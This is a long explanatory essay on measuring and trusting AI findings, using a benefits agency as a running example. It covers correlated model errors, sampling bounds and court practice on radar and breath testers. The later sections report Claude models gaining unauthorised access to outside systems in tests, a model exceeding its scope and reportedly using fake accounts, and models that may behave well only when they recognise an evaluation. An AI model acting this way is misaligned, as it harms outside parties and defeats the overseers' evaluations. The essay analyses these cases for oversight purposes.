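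If exceptions are allowed, people may find too many of them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 summary of 136 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. The clinicians' informal predictions were more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies, though the clinicians presumably thought they were noticing things the formulas had missed. If the agency's caseworkers overruled the system in 1,000 ordinary disagreements, they would correct about 174 errors and introduce about 826. The agency could reasonably require a caseworker who wants to overrule a finding to name the decisive fact and confirm that the system did not have it. Caseworkers with only a doubt could still send the case to the thorough check.

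### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

*Epistemic Deference to AI*, by Benjamin Lange, applies the total-evidence view to AI. Lange grants that some systems may qualify as epistemic authorities, but argues that the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. A good statistical record can make users assume that the system has already considered whatever they know. Human experts hesitate and give reasons, which helps others notice when a question is beyond the expert's competence, but many AI systems show no such signs. Experts who always defer to a system may also lose the skills needed to notice its failures.

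Lange's rule is that users should defer by default and withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

It seems fair to read this rule as letting an institution treat conclusions as settled, provided that someone there watches for the four situations. The condition concerns reasons the user already has, and under the rule the user otherwise defers. If a caseworker instead had to search every file for evidence the system lacked, nothing would be settled, because the caseworker would be checking every file.

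Much of that work does not need a caseworker. Software can hold back findings about joint accounts if the agency tested the system only on people with individual accounts. Bias is almost invisible in a single file, so an analyst has to look for it across thousands. The claimant usually has the missing evidence, so the agency has to tell the claimant about the finding and wait for an answer before it cuts the benefit. Otherwise, the claimant can already be behind on rent by the time the agency receives the lease.

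The condition about disagreement is too narrow for an institution. Lange's rule would let an agency ignore the bare disagreement of a caseworker who is right 80% of the time with a system that is right 95% of the time, because the two are not comparable. Yet findings the caseworker disputes are wrong about 13 times as often as findings the caseworker accepts. A person who must choose between two answers may have to ignore such a weak signal, but an agency can use it to decide which findings its investigators should check.

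Lange concluded in 2025 that few AI systems would easily meet the requirements for this kind of authority, which include sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when one of the four situations arises. Narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation came closest. The last two requirements concern the institution at least as much as the model, so greater accuracy alone will not meet them.

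### How human reviewers perform

The calculations above assume that the caseworker judges each case independently of the system's answer. Reviewers usually see the answer first, and many accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. If the caseworker goes along with the system in 70% of cases and thinks independently in the rest, the detection rate drops from 80% to 24%, and 3,800 of the 5,000 errors pass. The clinician in the chest X-ray example by Huang and colleagues caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. At that rate, the caseworker would miss about 4,550 of the 5,000.

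Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured the combined effect in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI did separately and together. Across 370 results, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison is strict, since an institution may not know in advance which of the two is better, but it is the right one for an agency that has already measured its system at 95% and its caseworkers at 80%.

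The average combines very different results from different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The combined result came close to that limit for birds, presumably because people could often tell when the AI was wrong. With reviews, people were hardly better than chance and had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

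The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern is more likely to last. Combining people with AI tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As systems improve, the AI will be better at more tasks. An agency that gives caseworkers the final decision on those tasks should expect to lose accuracy, unless the caseworkers have evidence that the system lacks.

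More recent evidence from medicine shows how much the method of combining opinions matters. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses based on over 2,100 written descriptions of patients. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made systematically different errors. Adding a single model to a group of people improved accuracy, and so did adding a person to a group of models.

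In that study the doctors and the models diagnosed each case separately, and the researchers combined their answers by a fixed rule. No doctor had to decide whether to defer to an AI diagnosis, so automation bias could not arise. The agency could copy this by asking caseworkers to record an answer before it shows them the system's. Caseworkers would then have to work through the whole file, which takes longer than the few minutes needed to glance over a finished finding. The doctors and models also worked from the same written vignettes, so the study does not measure what reviewers gain from information that only they have, such as a conversation with the patient.

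### Whether a second AI system is an independent check

In the earlier example, the ten-cent check by a second AI system caught few errors because the two systems tended to miss the same things. Researchers have measured how often real models fail in the same way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models. One dataset held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and another held those of 349 models to 12,032 questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

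On the 71-model dataset, each question had three wrong options, so when two models were both wrong, they would have chosen the same answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time on average. On the 349-model dataset, where most questions had ten options, chance agreement was about 13% and actual agreement was 42%. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance. A third test asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand, and the models' differences from these human ratings were also strongly correlated, at about 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

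Shared origins explain some of this. On the larger dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. But buying from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. On the smaller dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

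More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. On the smaller dataset, pairs of models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate of agreement on wrong answers about 13 points higher. This may be partly because weak models miss easy questions for many different reasons, while strong ones mainly miss questions with a tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect, since two good models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others. The models date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's much more accurate systems will be less useful as checks on one another than these figures suggest.

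The agency needs to know how often the second system errs on cases the first system gets wrong. It cannot use the 60% directly, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Suppose the second system errs on 60% of the first system's mistakes and is right in 95% of all cases. The table compares the second system with the caseworker, assuming that every disagreement goes to a thorough check that is always right.

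| Reviewer | Disagreements | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker, right 80% of the time, independent errors | 23,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Caseworker, right 80% of the time, errs on 60% of the system's mistakes | 19,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Second AI, right 95% of the time, errs on 60% of the system's mistakes | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The second AI is efficient at finding some of the errors, since half of the disagreements it produces expose one, but it is poorly suited to finding the rest. An agency with few investigators might well start with the second AI. An agency that needs an error rate of 1% would have to add a reviewer that makes different mistakes.

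Diversity is not always worth a loss of accuracy, however. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms ranked applicants with language models. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection. (Correlation had a cost for applicants, some of whom every firm rejected, and that problem grows when many institutions use one system.)

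Correlated errors also distort measurements. Many developers use one model to judge another's answers because it is cheaper than paying experts. If the judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, it will approve every error the two models share. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and the judge on 85%, with both right on 68% and both wrong on 13%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge approves about 76% of the model's answers and overstates its accuracy by about 6 points.

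Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. The researchers recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge on questions with known answers. Without this calibration, an agency that used a second AI to estimate its system's error rate could be badly misled about the number all its other calculations depend on.

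### Errors that every attempt shares

Another inexpensive check is to run the same system several times and see whether its answers agree. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, examined how well such agreement indicates a correct answer on difficult office work. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 make ten attempts at each task from a benchmark of investment banking, consulting and law, on which a single attempt succeeded only 36% of the time. They then divided the answers into 1,692 claims, such as a revenue figure or the reading of a contract clause, and compared the claims with experts' grading criteria.

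All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed answers were wrong. If the attempts had erred independently, each with a 40% chance of being wrong, all ten would have been wrong on about one claim in 10,000. In some of these errors, every attempt left out something the task required. An AI judge applied the grading criteria, so a few of the errors may be grading mistakes, but these could hardly account for a third of the answers.

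The attempts disagreed on the other 775 claims. At least one attempt had the right answer for 74% of them, while the most common answer was right for only 47%. A majority vote would therefore have rejected many correct answers. This supports the agency's policy of investigating disagreements instead of counting votes.

Zhang and colleagues built a system, also called VeriHarness, in which a model checks its own attempts against the source files. One part investigates disagreements, and another looks for evidence against the claims that all the attempts share. In their illustration, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft report, and a third reports 120 million from the final version. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is the right figure. But all three attempts give the revenue in dollars, and only a check of the source reveals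 that it should be in euros.

A single attempt by Opus 4.8 scored an average of 49.6 across five benchmarks. Investigating disagreements and correcting the work raised the score to 54.3, challenging agreed claims raised it to 52.6, and doing both raised it to 56.1. So a model can find some of its own errors if it goes back to the evidence. When the system could only choose the best of the ten attempts, it gained 4.1 points over a single attempt. A version with the same files and tools but no checking procedure gained about half as much, so access to the files was not enough for the full gain.

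The shared errors were much harder to remove. In the banking, consulting and law tasks, choosing among attempts gained 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed but only 0.6 points when they all gave the same answer. The part of the system that challenged agreed claims never rejected a correct one, but it failed to reject many wrong ones. In about 70% of those failures, it had checked an intermediate result, found it correct, and missed an error in a later step.

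The researchers also let the model write new checking instructions after studying its failures on practice tasks. In separate runs on two benchmarks, the model warned that a recalculation that matches earlier attempts does not confirm them. The agency could likewise run its system ten times on the bank statement and get $400 a month each time, without learning that the money was the sister's rent.

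## Establishing a track record

To learn how often its system is wrong, the agency has to sample its own cases and find out what really happened in each.

The agency should first state the kind of conclusion it wants to test. "Undeclared income" is too broad, because matching a deposit to an employer's payroll is a different task from working out whose money passed through a shared account. The agency should also define an error before it sees any results. For example, it should already have decided whether a report of $400 a month since March counts as an error when the truth is $380 since April.

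The agency then draws cases at random from the findings the system made in ordinary work, not from a supplier's demonstration cases or files that caseworkers found interesting. This sample measures how often the system is wrong when it reports income. To learn how often the system misses income, the agency needs another sample, from files in which the system reported nothing.

Investigators establish the truth in each case without using the system. They ask for leases, phone landlords and employers, and record their own answer before they see the system's reasoning. If this takes three hours of staff time per case, checking a sample of 1,000 costs about $150,000, compared with $2.5 million for a half-hour check of every finding.

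The investigators count errors separately by severity, because the agency can tolerate far more wrong start dates that cost a claimant $30 than false findings that lead to an eviction.

Suppose they find 10 errors in the 1,000 cases, none of them severe. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate may be higher. The agency therefore calculates a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%, which is the error rate at which a sample of this size would contain 10 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. It then compares this bound with the break-even rate. If an error costs $2,000, the break-even rate is about 2.25%, and the agency can stop checking findings of this kind one by one. If an error costs $20,000, the break-even rate is about 0.22%, and the agency should keep checking.

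Some cases will stay unresolved, perhaps because the claimant has moved away. If there were 30 of these and all were errors, the upper bound would be about 5% instead of 1.7%. The decision may therefore depend more on the unresolved cases than on the ten known errors.

### The rule of three

When a sample contains no errors at all, the agency can work out the bound without a computer. Suppose the system is wrong in a share p of cases and its errors are independent. Each case has a 1 − p chance of being right, so the chance that n cases in a row are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

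(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A sample of 300 cases without an error supports the claim that the error rate is under 1%, and a sample of 3,000 supports "under 0.1%".

A single error makes the sample less convincing. The agency then has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none, and the bound rises to about 4.74/n. Further errors raise it again:

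| Errors found | Cases needed to support "under 1%" | Cases needed to support "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The smallest sample that would let a system pass is usually a bad choice. The agency can show that a system's error rate is below 2.25% with only about 133 cases, provided none contains an error. But a system that is wrong 1% of the time, which should pass, will make at least one error in about three-quarters of such samples and fail. With 1,000 cases, the agency can allow up to 14 errors and still show that the rate is below 2.25%, and the same system will pass about 92% of the time.

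A 95% confidence bound of 1% means that a system with a higher error rate would produce a sample this clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. The difference matters when a supplier can retake the test. A system that is wrong in exactly 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If the supplier can take the test ten times, each time with new cases, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. The agency should therefore keep the results of every sample it draws, including those the system failed.

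### Groups that the sample barely covers

Suppose that 5% of claimants share a bank account. A random sample of 300 findings will include about 15 of them. If the system is right about all 15, the upper bound on its error rate for this group is still about 18%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 20% because it is less accurate in small samples.) So a sample that supports an error rate "under 1%" for claimants in general supports only "under 18%" for those who share an account, like the claimant with the sister.

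The agency would need a random sample of about 6,000 cases to include 300 people with shared accounts, and investigating them all would cost $900,000. Investigating 300 cases drawn directly from that group would cost $45,000, but this works only if the agency can identify the group in its records. A bank can list joint accounts, but no list exists of people who collect a relative's rent in their own account.

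Testing many groups creates a smaller problem. Each 95% bound has up to a one-in-twenty chance of being too low, so an agency that calculates bounds for twenty groups should not be surprised if one group is worse than its bound.

### Error rates too low to show by testing

The audit of 1,000 findings found no disasters. By the rule of three, this supports the claim that fewer than 0.3% of findings lead to one, which would still allow up to 300 disasters a year. If the agency will tolerate only one a year, it needs 300,000 findings without a disaster, and investigators would have to check every finding made over three years.

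Aircraft engineers faced a much harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a control system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

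Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Several separately written programs could vote on each answer, but the expected gain depends on their failing independently, and no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

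Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough to meet the same target. A benefits system might qualify, since it could process years of old files in a few days, but the tester also has to know the right answer to each test, and finding that answer often takes much longer than running the program. At three hours per case, investigating 300,000 cases would occupy about 540 people for a year.

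Self-driving cars fall between these examples. About one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no deadlier than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating reliability takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that this would take the fleets of 2016 decades or centuries, and that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Larger fleets cover the distance faster, but they carry passengers on public roads, so much of the evidence arrives after someone has decided to let the cars operate.

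Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that science can support only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. For the agency, "under 2%" is a modest claim and well within reach. The agency should measure its ordinary errors and protect against disasters in some other way, such as a rule that nobody loses housing support because of an AI finding alone.

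### What evidence about the design adds

The calculations so far have used only the system's results. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, criticizes Kalra and Paddock's approach for this. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and these already give some confidence in its safety. The writer and several colleagues had therefore asked how much a record of safe driving adds to what someone could already claim.

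Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to answer that question with few assumptions. An assessor can rarely say how likely every possible error rate is, but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is 0.1% or lower". The method then assumes the worst distribution of probabilities that fits the statement. If the agency wants to show that the rate is under 1%, the worst case puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After n cases without an error, the odds in favour of the claim are at least

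(0.9 × 0.999ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

Before any testing, the odds that the claim is true are 9 to 1. After 83 clean cases they reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, and this time the 95% is the probability that the claim is true. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 325 clean cases, and one who starts with 10% needs about 570. Good evidence about the design can therefore replace most of the testing, but a sceptic needs more clean cases than the rule of three requires.

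Such evidence also reduces the checking needed to show that disasters are rare, but not by enough. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that at most one finding in a million leads to a disaster. To reach 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the agency needs about 83,000 clean investigations instead of 300,000, but 83,000 is still most of a year's findings.

The initial confidence also needs a basis. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cautions that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people had before it. An engineer can read the code of a short conventional program that compares a payroll figure with a declaration, and see what it does with each kind of input. Nobody can read a large language model's parameters in the same way, so a claim of 90% confidence in one would rest mainly on how well earlier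 models had done. The agency can get stronger evidence from ordinary software around the model. For example, an engineer can inspect a filter that stops every finding about a joint account from reaching the claimant's file, and confirm that it works whatever the model does.

### What makes a track record void

A new version of an AI system starts without a track record of its own. In late 2026 this is the main practical difficulty, because developers replace models faster than anyone can test them thoroughly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the risk assessments that the AI company Anthropic writes about its own models. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By March 2026, METR (2026) was reviewing a report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's next report, in August, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. METR's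 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and assessed the models as they stood on 15 July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those sixteen weeks, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered it in mid-September.

More capable models also take longer to test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured tasks by how long they take skilled humans. They found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours. Experts would need 8,100 hours, or nearly five people's work for a year, to establish the right answers by redoing 300 tasks of 27 hours each.

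At the agency, an investigator may wait a fortnight for one lease, and an audit of 1,000 findings could easily take three months. The contract should therefore let the agency keep the old version until it has tested the new one. It doesn't have to start again from nothing. Suppose the two versions give the same answer in 98% of recent cases. Where they agree, the old record still applies. The old version's upper bound was 1.7%, so even if every changed answer were wrong, the new version's error rate would be at most about 3.7%. That is too high, so investigators examine 200 of the changed answers and find 10 wrong. The upper bound for changed answers is then about 8.5%, which adds less than 0.2 points to the total, and the new version has a bound of about 1.9% after 200 investigations instead of 1,000. (Because this adds two 95% bounds, the agency can be sure of only 90% confidence in the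 result.)

A change in the population can invalidate the track record even if the software stays the same. Suppose the system is wrong about 0.5% of claimants with individual accounts and 10% of those who share an account. If 5% of claimants share one, the overall error rate is about 1%. If rents rise and more people move in with relatives, raising that share to 20%, the error rate becomes 2.4%, which is above the agency's break-even rate.

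A test overstates a model's accuracy if the model saw some of the questions in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examines a set of tasks that METR has used to measure how well models do long pieces of work. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks had public solutions, so developers had almost certainly trained models on them. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used in its final measurements. If a model gets every familiar question right and 10% of the new ones wrong, a test with 34% familiar questions will show an error rate of 6.6% instead of 10%. The agency can largely avoid this problem by sampling findings about recent months, which the model cannot have seen in training. It should not give the investigated files to the supplier if it wants to use them to test the next version.

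Outcomes that come to light only when the agency acts are also misleading. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 findings are wrong and the agency acts on all 100,000, but only 300 of the wronged claimants appeal and win. Counting successful appeals would give an error rate of 0.3% rather than 1%. The claimants who did not appeal are not a random selection, since they may have been ill, unable to find the lease, or afraid of the agency. The same problem arises if the agency drops the doubtful 5% of findings, which are wrong far more often, and investigates only the rest. A good record on the findings it investigated does not justify acting on the kind it dropped.

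The last way to make a track record unreliable is to let the system influence the answers it is scored against. If investigators read its explanation first and are persuaded in half of the cases where it is wrong, the measured error rate is half the real one. Anthropic's search for misconduct by its own models shows how hard this is to avoid at scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent and found three of the incidents. The scan missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and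 no others of similar severity.

No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic had good reason to search them with a model. But finding four known incidents is limited evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and these four may have been easier to recognise than most, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner. People could read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared, but if they read 3,000 and found no incidents, the rule of three implies that as many as 9,200 of the 9.2 million could still contain one.

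### When a system may behave differently in a test

The rule of three also assumes that the system treats a test case like any other case. This assumption is safe for a speed meter but less safe for a model that can recognise a test or has something to gain from misleading its evaluators.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a cybersecurity exercise with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models, so the agency cannot apply that rate to a model that reads bank statements. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's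 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason, which may be better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

More tests of the same kind cannot settle such a disagreement. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that its system behaves well only when it recognises a test. The system then passes 300 staged tests. It would have passed them whether it always behaves well or does so only in tests, so the chance is still 5%, and would still be 5% after 30,000 tests.

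The agency's audit avoids much of this problem because investigators choose the cases at random after the system has made its findings in real work, so there is no staged test for it to recognise. Recording their own answer first matters especially if the developer trained the system to satisfy reviewers, because the system may then argue just as persuasively when it is wrong. The audit cannot rule out bad behaviour confined to rare cases, since a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them.

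Developers often point to the good behaviour of earlier models to show that a new one is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as evidence that a severe and pervasive form of misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) This argument works only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models and if the new models resemble them. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

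Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the method would give the same result at a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

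If a model did no harm because it was not capable of much, its record is poor evidence about a more capable successor. METR's review in October 2025 relied partly on the models' limited capabilities, a reassurance that stops applying as models improve. Past good behaviour is better evidence when the system had real opportunities to do harm, someone independent would have noticed any harm, and the new version has much the same abilities and powers.

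The agency can control what the system is allowed to do even if it knows little about the model. A system that can only write an amount and a date into a file does limited damage, provided that no payment stops until the claimant has had time to answer. If the agency later allows the system to stop payments itself, the audit of 1,000 findings will not have tested that use.

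## How instruments and computer records came to be trusted

Courts faced the agency's problem long before AI. For more than seventy years, judges have decided when to accept a machine's output without an expert to vouch for it. They now accept radar readings, breath tests and police databases that nobody in the courtroom could explain in detail. Most of these practices have worked tolerably well, but one in England helped convict hundreds of innocent people.

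### What stands behind an ordinary reading

A shopper who buys a kilogram of apples does not test the shop's scale. The shopper relies on work that others did earlier under legal metrology, the law of measurement.

Before a manufacturer can sell a new model of scale for use in trade, a testing body has to approve its design. Engineers there test a sample in heat and cold and on an unsteady power supply, place loads off-centre, and look for ways to tamper with the result. The approval covers only that design, so a manufacturer that changes a part affecting the measurement has to apply again.

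A scale of an approved design can still leave the factory badly adjusted, so someone calibrates each one by comparing it with weights of known mass. A laboratory has compared those weights with more accurate ones, and the chain continues up to a national standard. A radar speed meter needs a different kind of standard. It sends out a radio wave, and a moving car reflects the wave at a slightly different frequency. The difference is

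2 × v × f ÷ c

where v is the car's speed, f is the frequency of the wave and c is the speed of light. At 24.15 gigahertz, a common frequency for police radar, each mile per hour adds about 72 cycles per second. An officer can therefore test the device by holding a vibrating tuning fork in front of it. A fork that vibrates 3,600 times a second should give a reading of 50 mph.

No calibration is perfect, so the rules set a tolerance. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, whose recommendations many countries write into law, sets limits for an ordinary shop scale with 5-gram steps. For loads of up to 2.5 kilograms, the scale may be wrong by up to 2.5 grams when new and 5 grams in use. German police subtract 3 km/h from speed readings up to 100 km/h, and 3% from higher ones, before setting the fine. This deduction gives the driver the benefit of the uncertainty, whereas the caseworker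 at the benefits agency never saw the 93% confidence figure.

Instruments also drift, so their verification expires. Germany requires a new verification every year for police speed meters and every two years for most shop scales.

Finally, the person affected can challenge the result. German courts accept a reading from an approved, verified and correctly operated speed meter unless there is a concrete sign of error. But a driver can hardly find such a sign without data to examine. In 2019 Saarland's state constitutional court overturned a speeding fine because the device had not stored the raw data behind the reading. Most other German courts have not followed that ruling, though the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2020 that drivers can in principle demand measurement data that the authorities keep outside the case file.

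Approved instruments sometimes turn out to be faulty. In 2021 the maker of the Leivtec XV3, an approved German speed meter, asked police to stop using it after it gave wrong readings in tests.

### Radar

In the early 1950s, American prosecutors who relied on a radar reading often had to bring an engineer to court to explain how radar works. The explanation was the same every time, and it could cost far more than the fine. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ended this practice in *State v. Dantonio* (1955) by taking judicial notice that radar measures speed reliably, so prosecutors no longer needed an expert to prove it.

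The court settled only that radar can measure speed. The prosecution still had to show that officers had set up and tested the particular device properly, and the driver could still argue that the reading came from another car. This division is sensible because radar's ability to measure speed is the same in every case, so proving it again could not change the result, while whether an officer tested the device that morning varies.

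*Dantonio* concerned radar at the roadside, and its general point did not fully carry over when police began to use radar from moving patrol cars. A moving device measures how fast the two cars are approaching each other, then subtracts the patrol car's own speed, which it works out from reflections off the road. If the patrol car is doing 50 mph and an oncoming car 55, they approach each other at 105. But if the device picks up a lorry ahead instead of the road, it may calculate the patrol car's speed as 40 and report the other car at 65. In *State v. Hanson* (1978), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted moving radar only under certain conditions, including that the officer had checked the patrol car's speed independently and that the surroundings were unlikely to distort the reading. In 1979, after a local television station had shown a radar gun clocking a palm tree at 86 mph, a Miami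 judge heard expert evidence and excluded radar readings altogether.

New Jersey repeated the process with laser speed detectors. In 1998 a judge accepted one model, the LTI Marksman 20-20, without expert testimony in each case, but only at distances of up to 1,000 feet and not in heavy rain or falling snow. The ruling in effect specified which device had been validated and under what conditions. When police switched to another manufacturer's laser, an appeals court held in *State v. Green* (2010) that the earlier ruling did not cover it.

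### Breath testers and their software

A breath tester is harder to vouch for than early radar because software calculates the result. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered Dräger's Alcotest 7110. The defendants wanted to examine its source code, the program as its engineers had written it, and experts for both sides eventually reviewed it.

The defence's experts criticised much of the programming, but the court found only one fault that could make the reported result wrong. The machine normally takes two breath samples and requires a third if the first two differ too much. With a third sample, the program could miscalculate the final figure. The court ordered a correction. In the meantime, lawyers could recalculate the result by hand from the individual measurements on the printout.

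Ordinary testing could easily have missed this fault, since most people give only two samples. The same litigation also showed that many women over 60 could not provide the 1.5 litres of breath the machine required, so police might have charged them with refusing the test. No code review would have found this problem. The court lowered the minimum for this group to 1.2 litres, required recalibration every six months, and told prosecutors to give defendants the main calibration documents. Under these conditions, the court accepted the machine as scientifically reliable.

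Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court had to decide what happens when someone skips a calibration step. To calibrate an Alcotest, a technician feeds it vapour from an alcohol solution heated to 34°C. A cooler solution gives off less alcohol, by roughly 7% per degree. If the solution is one degree too cold, the machine is calibrated as if the weak vapour were full strength, and it will overstate every later result by about 7%. A driver with a true level of 0.075% would then test at the legal limit of 0.08%.

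Under New Jersey's procedure for calibrating breath-test machines, technicians had to check the temperature of the solution with a thermometer traceable to the national standard. In 2016 prosecutors charged a police sergeant with certifying calibrations without doing this check. The sergeant had worked on machines used for more than 20,000 breath tests.

The state argued that other parts of the procedure would have revealed a wrong temperature. The court ruled the results inadmissible anyway, although nobody had shown that any particular driver's result was wrong. It reasoned that the results' special status depended on the whole procedure, and without the thermometer the state could not show that this status was still justified. The benefits agency would be in a similar position if it discovered that investigators had filled in audit forms without phoning any landlords. The findings might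 all be correct, but the agency would have no track record to support them.

### A database with nothing to calibrate it against

A database entry raises a different problem because it can be accurate at first and become wrong later. In 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to a sheriff's department in Alabama to collect something from an impounded truck. An investigator asked whether there was a warrant for Herring's arrest, and a neighbouring county's computer listed one. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within about fifteen minutes, a clerk looking for the paper copy discovered that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier.

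In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court assumed that the arrest had violated the Constitution but held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors could still use the drugs and the gun. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that deterring an isolated, careless record-keeping mistake does not justify letting a guilty person go free. Exclusion would be justified if the police had recklessly maintained the database or knowingly made false entries, and perhaps if errors were routine.

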